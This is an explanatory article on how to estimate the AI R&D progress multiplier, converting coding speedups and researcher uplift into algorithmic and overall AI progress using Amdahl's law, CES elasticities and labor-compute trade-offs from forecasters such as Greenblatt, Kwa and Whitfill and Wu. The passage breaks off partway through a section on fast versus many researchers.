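# Estimating the AI R&D Progress Multiplier from Partial Automation

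## What an AI R&D progress multiplier measures

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI systems speed up AI research and development (R&D). A multiplier of 1 means AI doesn't change the pace, and a multiplier of 2 means a company improves its methods twice as fast as it would without AI tools. Forecasters use the multiplier to estimate how soon AI systems might do most of the work of AI development. Nobody observes it directly, because there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare against.

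Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, make progress by repeating a cycle. Researchers think of a change that might improve a model, write the code to try it, run the experiment and study the results. If the change works, they try it again at a larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research, describes the goal of this cycle as an improvement that goes into the training run of a core model. Researchers also have to write tests to evaluate the model, build infrastructure for large experiments and catch bugs, and a failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

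Computing power, or compute, is scarce throughout the typical month described in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). One large new training run uses most of the chips. Research teams share the rest, and each team completes about one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between to find bugs. While one team writes code, another team's experiment is using the chips, so a team that suddenly codes ten times faster may have to wait for them.

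### The definition

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, gives a company a multiplier of 1.5 if it makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier more fully. It compares two versions of a leading AI project, one that uses AI to speed up its research and one that is not allowed to. The multiplier is the number of weeks the project without AI needs to match one week of progress by the project with it.

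The multiplier measures only algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that get more capability out of the same compute. A company can also build a better model by buying more chips and training a bigger one, but neither version of the project is allowed to do much of that. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest letting the largest training run grow by at most 1%.

"Without AI" needs a careful definition because AI models are also what the project studies. The project without AI help may still experiment on models and use them in fixed roles, such as generating synthetic training data, but it may not use them to think up, rank or carry out experiments. Its human workforce keeps growing on the old trend, so a company that stopped hiring because AI did the work would still be compared with the larger staff it would otherwise have had. All elapsed time counts, including the wait for experiments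 to finish.

A multiplier of 2 means that researchers make two years' worth of unaided algorithmic progress in one calendar year. If unaided researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every year, researchers with a multiplier of 2 halve it twice in a year, to a quarter of what it was. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because the multiplier applies only to algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to compute, so if compute grows at its usual pace, the year brings about one and a half years of overall progress.

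*AI Futures Model* (2025), an update from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, renames the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" without changing the quantity it refers to.

### From coding speed to overall progress

Most public claims about AI speeding up AI research are about a quantity other than the multiplier, usually a larger one. A coding speedup is how many times more code of equal quality a person produces per hour of coding. Researcher uplift is how many times faster all employees would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. These gains contribute to algorithmic progress, and then to overall AI progress, which also includes the effect of larger training runs.

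Kwa (2026), writing at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated researcher uplift from Anthropic's report that daily merged code per contributor had risen to eight times its 2021–2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. He assumed that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps them only with coding. In his simplest model, researchers still spend half their time coding, so the coding speedup is also eight, and researcher uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

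To get from there to research progress, Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and arrived at 1.77. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research essay about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. On that split, Kwa's 1.77 becomes about 1.5, so an eightfold gain in coding speeds up overall AI progress by about half.

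Even the figure of eight is probably too high. AI may write longer code for the same job, and people ask it for things they would never have written by hand. For these reasons, Kwa estimates researcher uplift at about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Researcher uplift is smaller than the coding speedup because people at these companies also plan, argue, read results and write them up. OpenAI observes that as agents take over the coding, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the working day and become the bottleneck. The two numbers can be fairly close while speedups are small. In a 2026 forecast update from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the current coding speedup at about 2, based partly on Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI R&D labor.

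Algorithmic progress lags behind researcher uplift because it also depends on compute for experiments. Greenblatt reasons that if a company's employees worked ten times faster and the company also had ten times the compute for experiments, research would go ten times faster. AI tools supply the extra labor but leave compute about the same. The gap grows with the size of the speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding a hundred times faster would make algorithmic progress only about five times faster.

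Overall progress speeds up even less, because part of it comes from spending more on training, which better research tools don't directly affect. In Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, fitting three years of overall progress into one year with constant compute takes six years' worth of software progress.

It is easy to miss a step in this chain. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa estimates that a doubling would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, while Greenblatt estimates about 5.3. Both use the same rule for combining labor and compute, but Kwa's figure is for doubling algorithmic progress, while Greenblatt's is for doubling overall progress, which is what Anthropic's statement was about.

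The numbers do not have to shrink in this order. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that an AI with superb judgment about which experiments to run but no ability to code could more than double the pace of research, even if implementing experiments took up half of researchers' time and got no faster. A coding speedup would not capture this gain. There was little sign of such a gain at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote and people still set the research priorities.

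### Four readings of "productivity uplift"

Anthropic had published a figure of 4x for the productivity uplift from Mythos Preview, based on a staff survey. Outsiders could not tell what the 4x referred to, so Greenblatt wrote his essay, which distinguishes four possible meanings.

Serial labor acceleration, also called researcher uplift, is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up at all their work, including meetings, for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and its AI tools. Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the company's staff would have to grow to make up for losing AI, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the current staff. Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The fraction of work done by AI is a share, such as the share of lines of code that a model wrote.

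A hypothetical team can score very differently on each measure. Its ten members split their week evenly between coding and other work, both before and after adopting AI. AI makes their coding four times faster and writes 90% of the lines, so they produce four times as much code and the same amount of other work. Suppose the value of their work is the square root of the product of code and other work, so that increasing code alone adds less and less value. Suppose also that a team's pace rises with the square root of its headcount.

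| Reading of "uplift" | The team's score | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | 2x | Four times the code and the same amount of other work is worth as much as twice of both |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 4x | Without AI, it takes forty people to go twice as fast as ten |
| Current work acceleration | 2.5x | By hand, the week's code would take two weeks and the other work another half week |
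| Fraction of work done by AI | 90% of lines | A careless reader could turn this into "10x" |

The gap between the serial and parallel scores depends on how hard it is to divide research among extra people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. The factory will not double its output per robot-hour in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A 4x parallel acceleration therefore speeds up progress much less than a 4x serial one. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the true serial figure at Anthropic was about 1.55x. He wrote that if he came to believe the figure was 4x, he would expect full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

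### Speed uplift and value uplift

The imaginary team's current work acceleration (2.5x) is higher than its serial labor acceleration (2x) because the team changed which tasks it did once writing code took less time. METR (2026) distinguishes speed uplift, which is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, from value uplift, which is how much more valuable a person's total work is with AI.

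Speed uplift also depends on which tasks are measured. The team's pre-AI week of work would now take five-eighths of a week, an uplift of 1.6x. Its current week of work would have taken two and a half weeks without AI, an uplift of 2.5x. Value uplift lies between the two, and METR shows that it generally does, provided that people spend their time where it is most valuable and know how much time AI saves them on each task. If they misjudge the savings, value uplift may not lie between the two.

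The range of uplift figures widens as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. METR gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes. A document always takes an hour, while AI cuts a code change from five hours to one. The uplift is 1.67x on the tasks the engineer did before AI, 2.24x in the value of their output, and 3x on the tasks they do with AI.

Suppose a researcher has AI build an interactive dashboard of her data that would have taken far longer by hand. The dashboard adds a lot to her speed uplift, but the project hardly needs it. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR gives a similar example, an academic's small website. If four hours of a forty-hour week go into work that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, the speed uplift for the whole week is 3.9x, even if AI did nothing for the other thirty-six hours. The gain in value could be close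 to zero. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Its respondents reported a median speed uplift of 3x and value uplifts of 1.4x to 2x.

Value uplift is therefore the better guide to the progress multiplier, but it still measures individuals. METR cautions that even a correct figure for each researcher would leave out changes in how a company organizes its work and any research AI agents do on their own.

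### The multiplier now and progress over time

A multiplier is a relative speed at a given moment, and a high one does not guarantee that research will get very far. *AI 2027* illustrates this with an extreme case. If researchers have been halving the cost of training a certain class of model every year, a multiplier of 100 would let them halve it every 3.65 days until they ran out of improvements. If ordinary research would have reached that point in five to ten years, research with AI would reach it in 18 to 37 days.

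Ideas get harder to find well before research reaches any hard limit. The AI Futures Project overlooked this in its early timelines model, which assumed that a lasting 2x uplift would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. It corrected the mistake in December 2025. The correction, together with lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, pushed back the forecast for a superhuman coder by about two years.

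The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, growth gets harder as A rises.

With β = 1 and constant effort, a project that starts at an efficiency of 1 and gains 1 in its first year without AI will gain 1 every year after that. A lasting multiplier of 2 raises the gain to 2 a year, so the project with AI grows twice as fast at the start. After four years, the project without AI has an efficiency of 5 and is growing by 20% a year, while the project with AI has an efficiency of 9 and is growing by about 22%. The multiplier is still 2, because the project with AI would go back to gaining 1 a year if it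 lost its AI tools. The growth rates are close because that project has used up the easier ideas sooner. Someone who compared only the growth rates at that point would conclude that AI was hardly helping.

Evidence on the size of the multiplier comes from inventories of research tasks, controlled trials with developers, measurements of review time, and tests of how long a task AI agents can complete and how well they do research alone. Researchers also draw on surveys, company records of code and agent use, and the observed rate of AI progress.

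## How a coding speedup becomes a researcher speedup in theory

Kwa's step from an eightfold coding speedup to a researcher uplift of about 2.8 is one case of a more general formula. Under different assumptions about how useful extra code is when nothing else has sped up, the same coding speedup could give an uplift of 1.8 or 4.5.

Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week. Before AI, she spends twenty hours coding and twenty on everything else, such as planning, reading results and going to meetings. AI then makes her coding ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The share of her time spent coding before AI is β = 0.5, and the coding speedup is g = 10. Assume for now that she never has to wait for computing power.

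### Amdahl's law

The simplest approach is to work out how long her old week's work takes now. Twenty hours of coding shrink to two and the other twenty hours stay as they were. She finishes in 22 hours, which makes her about 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, and they use it to work out how much a whole system speeds up when one part of it does:

speedup = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

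Increasing g soon adds little to the speedup. At g = 100 the speedup is 1.98, and if coding took no time it would be 2, because she would still have twenty hours of other work. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − β), so it depends only on the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how AI is changing the company's research, applies the law to organizations. As staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic also reports that its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

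Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of tasks. That suits a computer program, which has a set list of operations, but a researcher can change how much of each task she does when coding gets faster. For example, she might build five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to build.

### Changing the mix of work

Her gain from changing the mix depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, code and other work are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values, more of one is nearly as good as more of the other. Economists build σ into what they call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Kwa uses this one for a single researcher:

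Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the value of her output, C is how much code she produces and N is how much other work she does. All three equal 1 before AI, so C = 10 means ten times as much code as before. If she divides her hours so as to make Y as large as possible, her uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the outer exponent divides by zero, but U approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, and β = 0.5 gives the square root that Kwa used.

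The table works out the researcher's new week for four values of σ.

| σ | Hours of coding | Code produced | Other work done | Uplift at g = 10 | Uplift if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 4.8x | 1.5x | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 10x | 1x | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 36.4 | 18x | 0.2x | 5.5 | No limit |

At σ = 0, the researcher can't use extra code unless her planning and analysis increase with it. She cuts coding to under four hours a week and spends the rest of her time on other work, so that her output of both grows by the same proportion. At σ = 0.5, extra code has some value, perhaps as additional checks or variants of an experiment, but that value falls quickly as she writes more. She codes for half as long as before and still writes almost five times as much.

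At σ = 1 she keeps her old schedule. She produces ten times as much code but does the same amount of thinking, and her overall output rises to 3.2 times its old level. At σ = 2 code replaces her other work so well that she codes for 36 hours a week and nearly gives up the rest. She uses brute force to settle questions she would once have settled by reading or arguing.

These figures all assume that she moves her hours to where they are most productive. She might instead keep coding for twenty hours, out of habit or because she finds coding with AI more fun, as Kwa suspects some people do. At σ = 0 she would then gain nothing, because the extra code is useless without more of the other work. Her uplift would drop from 2.3 to 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and from 5.5 to 4.3 at σ = 2. It would stay the same only at σ = 1.

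The 1.8 at σ = 0.5 is the same number Amdahl's law gives, which can cause confusion when comparing papers. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025), an economic model of how AI affects research, matches Amdahl's law to a value equivalent to σ = 0.5, while Kwa's formula matches it to σ = 0. Both are correct, because Jones's comparison holds the time shares fixed and Kwa's formula lets them change.

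σ hardly matters for small speedups. Jones shows that a small improvement in research machines raises the pace of progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending, and the same rule works with shares of a researcher's time. If AI made coding 10% faster, the researcher would be 4.8% more productive at σ = 0 and 5% more productive at σ = 2. If AI made coding ten times faster, her productivity would be about three times as high at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.

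Amdahl's law gives the researcher's speedup on her old tasks, which is 1.8 for any σ. METR's rule is that the uplift in the value of her work lies between the speedups on her old and new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this rule for cases where doubling every kind of work doubles its total value. At σ = 2, her new week's work would have taken 9.2 times as long by hand, so she could truthfully report a ninefold speedup when the value of her work had risen by a factor of 5.5.

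### Estimates of σ

Nobody has measured σ directly for coding and the other work of AI research, but economists' estimates from related settings are well below 1. Jones draws on his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the contributions of different people combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. For the median field, the result is equivalent to a σ of about 0.5. Their data came from differences between people, so the figure may not hold for machines.

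In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of automation and growth in the United States, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that σ is 0.3 between tasks across the economy. (Jones is Charles Jones, whose growth equation Epoch AI used.) They start from published estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, most of them between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that σ between tasks must be lower still. They also point out that the share of income in US private business that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became far cheaper and more plentiful. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

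The estimate closest to AI research comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub as they adopted successive generations of AI tools. Developers using all the tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without them, 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), and only 1.3 times as many releases. Their model fits this pattern with a σ of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

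In the worked example, the uplift is 2.0 at σ = 0.25, 2.1 at σ = 0.3, and 2.3 at σ = 0.5. All three are closer to Amdahl's 1.8 than to the Cobb-Douglas 3.2. The software estimate may be too low for researchers, though, because a product must go through review and release before anyone benefits, while a researcher can learn from a script she runs once and deletes. Kwa works backward from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce and estimates that σ there is 0.5 or higher.

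### Different kinds of coding

The formula treats coding as a single task with a single speedup. Kwa also tries a version with two kinds of code. In it, AI speeds up low-stakes code by a large factor and high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences, by only the cube root of that factor. He assumes that neither kind easily replaces the other (σ = 0.5 between them) and keeps σ = 1 between code and everything else.

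Suppose the researcher used to split her coding evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code, and the tenfold speedup applies only to the low-stakes code. High-stakes code then goes about 2.2 times faster, and her uplift is 2.0 instead of 3.2. A researcher who applies the speedup on her easiest code to all her coding will greatly overestimate her uplift.

METR finds a similar problem in an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory combined a fivefold speedup with task categories that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and in effect assumed σ = 1. But the fivefold figure came from jobs people had asked Claude to do. Within a category such as writing memos, people tend to pick the jobs that Claude does fastest and do more of them. METR points out that with enough of this switching, the speedup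 on the observed jobs can be arbitrarily large while the gain in value is arbitrarily small.

The speedup also depends on which steps are next to each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps, in which AI can carry out several adjacent steps as one chain. A company can then benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, because the step lies in the middle of a chain. For example, if AI writes the code for an experiment and analyzes the results, a company might let it launch the experiment too. Two companies with the same share of work suited to AI could gain different amounts if in one of them the suitable steps are scattered among steps that need a person.

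### Time shares and new tasks

β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and a survey of current working hours will not reveal it. At σ = 0, the researcher now codes for only 9% of her week. Someone who took that 9% for β would calculate an uplift of 1.09 and conclude that AI was barely helping her. At σ = 2 the error goes the other way, because she now codes for 91% of her week.

AI also creates new work, such as checking the code it wrote. Suppose the code she used to write in a week takes two hours to produce with AI and another three to check. Five hours then replace twenty, so her coding speedup is four, and her uplift falls to 1.6 at σ = 0 and to 2.0 at σ = 1. Jones and Tonetti note that when tasks are complements (σ < 1), adding a new necessary task can easily reduce output, because that task can also hold up the rest.

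Other new tasks are optional, such as a dashboard a project hardly needs. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that if someone almost never did such a task before AI, that is evidence the task was worth little compared with the time it would have taken.

The CES formula gives such a task little weight because its β is close to zero. At σ = 1, a task with a β of zero adds nothing, however fast it becomes. If σ is well above 1, a task that used to take a tiny share of time can still matter once it is thousands of times faster. People who expect much faster coding to open up new ways of doing research have this case in mind.

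### Bottlenecks and ways around them

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones also uses matrix inversion to argue that σ is low. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

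Economic history supports the same conclusion at a larger scale. Jones and Tonetti calculate that about 87% of the productivity growth in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

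As AI speeds up one task after another, the remaining tasks take up more of the working week and limit how fast the research as a whole can go. One participant in an online discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, calculates that if AI doesn't help with 1% of the work of AI research, it can speed up the whole by at most 100 times.

The usual reply is that people work around bottlenecks. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model workers who spend the time automation frees on their remaining tasks. This makes those tasks more productive and changes how much a firm would gain by automating them too. Adding up each task's exposure to AI therefore gives a misleading total.

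The formula for U already accounts for the researcher moving time between tasks, which is not enough to remove the ceiling. At σ = 0, she shifts more than sixteen of her twenty coding hours to other work and still can't become more than twice as productive. To exceed that limit, she needs code that can replace some of her other work, or AI that helps with that work directly.

Code can replace some research judgment, because researchers with enough computing power can try every candidate idea instead of judging which one is best. Jones and Tonetti also point out that capital and labor substitute for each other more easily than σ alone implies, because firms can change which tasks they automate. An estimate of σ made while the division of work is fixed may therefore be too low for a company that is reorganizing around AI.

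Anthropic's case for continued acceleration relies more on direct help from AI. Its staff choose the direction and have AI run the experiments, so each person steers much more work than before. Anthropic adds that organizations may get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks, though its own backlog of code to review and ideas to pursue suggests that it had not yet caught up in mid-2026.

Even modest direct help matters. If AI made the researcher's other twenty hours of work 1.3 times faster, her uplift at σ = 0 would rise from 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than she would gain if coding took no time at all. Benjamin Jones finds the same pattern for whole fields of research. He assumes σ = 0.5 and a field that spends a third of its budget on machines. Infinitely capable machines would then make progress 2.25 times as fast if they did only their present tasks, 4 times as fast if they also took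 over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90% of them.

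## How researcher speed and computing power combine into progress

The researcher in the worked example never had to wait for computing power, but real researchers do. Working faster also does little for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs. An uplift of 4 therefore speeds up AI progress by much less than a factor of 4.

### Greenblatt's conversion

In an appendix to his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt converts researcher uplift into overall progress in two steps. The first uses a Cobb-Douglas function of labor and experiment compute, which is the compute a company has for testing ideas:

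algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

All three quantities equal 1 for a company without AI. With an uplift of 4 and unchanged compute, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The exponents add up to 1 because, he reasons, research speeds up by the full uplift only if compute grows by the same factor.

The second step accounts for larger training runs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as its "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. Suppose better algorithms double effective compute twice a year and larger training runs double it once. That makes three doublings a year, two-thirds of them from algorithms, which is the split Greenblatt assumes. An uplift of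 4 raises the algorithmic doublings from two to 4.3 a year and doesn't change the one from larger training runs. The total rises from three doublings a year to 5.3, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75 times the old pace.

To double overall progress, the company needs six doublings a year. Five of them have to come from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. This requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

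Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents. He considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, with the remainder going to compute, and he warns that the choice makes a big difference.

| Labor exponent | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 4 | Overall progress at an uplift of 4 | Uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 10 | 21 |
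| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 2.7 | 3.7 |

With an exponent of 0.7, a company with an uplift of 4 doubles its overall rate of progress. With an exponent of 0.3, the rate rises by about a third, and the company's researchers would have to become another five times faster to double it.

### How much uplift would double progress

The middle row of the table also includes Kwa's figure of about 3.5, which covers only algorithmic progress. Under Greenblatt's split, the same uplift makes overall progress 1.67 times as fast.

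Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. He describes his own formula as a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants. A different split between algorithms and training compute would be enough to produce a gap of this size between the two results. If the split is even, as in *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double, which requires an uplift of 7.4 under Greenblatt's exponents.

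Cotra works in the other direction, starting from a company whose overall progress has doubled and asking how much faster its researchers must be working. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. She also assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the required uplift in researcher speed is the square of that, or 4 to 9. Because ideas get harder to find, the company needs increasing uplift to hold its new pace, and she thinks it might need about 10 after several months. That figure is for sustaining twice the old growth rate, while Greenblatt's 5.3 is for the moment the speedup begins.

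Anthropic's own estimate is far higher. Its system card for Mythos Preview says a doubling would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x if the observed uplift is the 4x from its staff survey. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this estimate. In his formula, an uplift of 40 makes algorithmic progress 7.6 times as fast and overall progress 5.4 times as fast. For an uplift of 40 to only double overall progress, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, just below the bottom of his range.

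Anthropic's claim looks less odd if the survey overstated the real uplift. Greenblatt guessed that the real figure was 1.55, and ten times that is about 15. An exponent of one-third would then be enough. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders couldn't tell which uplift it assumed or how it expected compute to limit the gain.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

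Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1 between labor and compute, so faster researchers can speed up progress without limit on the same chips. He trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, because beyond that it matters whether labor can make up for a shortage of compute.

The next table keeps his weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and his two-thirds split but varies σ.

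| σ between labor and compute | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 4 | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 40 | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 2.2x | Impossible |
| 1 | 2.1x | 7.6x | 5.3 |
| 2.58 | 2.5x | 17x | 4.1 |

At σ = 0.5, infinitely fast researchers would make algorithmic progress only 2.2 times as fast and overall progress 1.8 times as fast, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for results. At σ = 0, working faster would not speed up progress at all. As with coding speedups, σ matters much less when the uplift is small. An uplift of 1.5 speeds up algorithmic progress by 22% at σ = 0.5 and by 27% at σ = 2.58.

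The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the first paper to estimate σ for compute and labor at frontier AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. They therefore fitted a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices. The slope, which is the estimate of σ, was 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers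 strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its frontier training runs. As models get larger, tests at close to full size take more compute, so the same amount of research compute allows fewer of them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, speeding up researchers adds no progress without more experiments.

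The same history can support both answers. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls to a tenth of its original level while frontier training runs grow a hundredfold, so a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Wages double, and the company spends a growing share of its money on compute. If we measure compute in raw units, the company has bought far more of the input that got cheaper, as we would expect if compute could replace staff. If we measure it in full-size experiments, the company has spent a growing share on the input whose price rose fastest, as we would expect if staff were useless without experiments.

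The contrast held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's further checks. They got 2.30 and −0.01 using only DeepMind, where the wage data are best, and 1.49 and −0.77 using only the years from 2020 on. They describe all the checks as giving similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate below 1, to 0.89. At values below 1, the gains from faster researchers have a ceiling.

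Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to the price of those experiments. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed its estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

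### Making scarce compute go further

The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, argues that they often can. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If AI systems could make such predictions more generally, a company might skip many of its large experiments.

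Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every one of them could run experiments of that size. A company with plenty of AI labor could also have AI agents check each experiment for bugs before it starts, compare its likely value with that of other experiments, and stop it once the important result is in. Forethought adds that research could move toward methods that need less compute, such as better prompts, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools).

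In Greenblatt's formula, learning twice as much from each unit of compute has the same effect as doubling experiment compute, which speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Combined with an uplift of 4, that would make algorithmic progress 2.9 times as fast instead of 2.15, and overall progress 2.3 times as fast. But the labor exponent already includes some of this gain, because people with more time to think will choose better experiments, so applying the whole factor of 1.37 would count some of the gain twice.

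The main objection is that the benefits of some ideas only become clear at full scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review of where the gains in language models came from, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the design it replaced that grows with the size of the training run. The review also describes a mistaken rule for scaling up models that lasted until 2022, perhaps partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. Researchers running only small experiments could easily have missed either improvement.

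Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithmic improvements depend on scale but doubts that this matters much overall. His example, which uses invented numbers, compares a company's 2025 model with a 2026 model that uses three times the training compute. Matching the 2026 model with the old algorithms would take about ten times the 2025 compute, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, they are 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is fairly small because compute grew only threefold. It would be much larger for an algorithm discovered before a thousandfold increase in compute.

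Davidson's argument is about how much algorithms improve when compute stays fixed. It doesn't show that small experiments can identify the right algorithms. Forethought also concedes that working around a compute shortage takes effort and may slow research. It points out that researchers have had new scales of compute to explore every few years, each with its own easy improvements, and would lose that advantage if compute stopped growing. Forethought originally estimated that software doubles one to four times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, but lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 times after accounting for fixed hardware.

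AI labor also uses compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a model of AI improving itself, separates the compute for experiments from the compute for running AI systems that do research, and either can run short. Suppose a company gives a fifth of its experiment compute to AI agents, and they produce an uplift of 4. The loss of experiment compute multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 0.8^0.45, or 0.90, so progress is 1.9 times as fast instead of 2.15 times. The company still benefits, but a conversion that ignores the compute the agents use will overstate the gain.

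### Fast researchers and many researchers

Greenblatt's formula uses serial uplift. Cotra compares a tenfold serial uplift to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched such an uplift by hiring more people, no matter how many.

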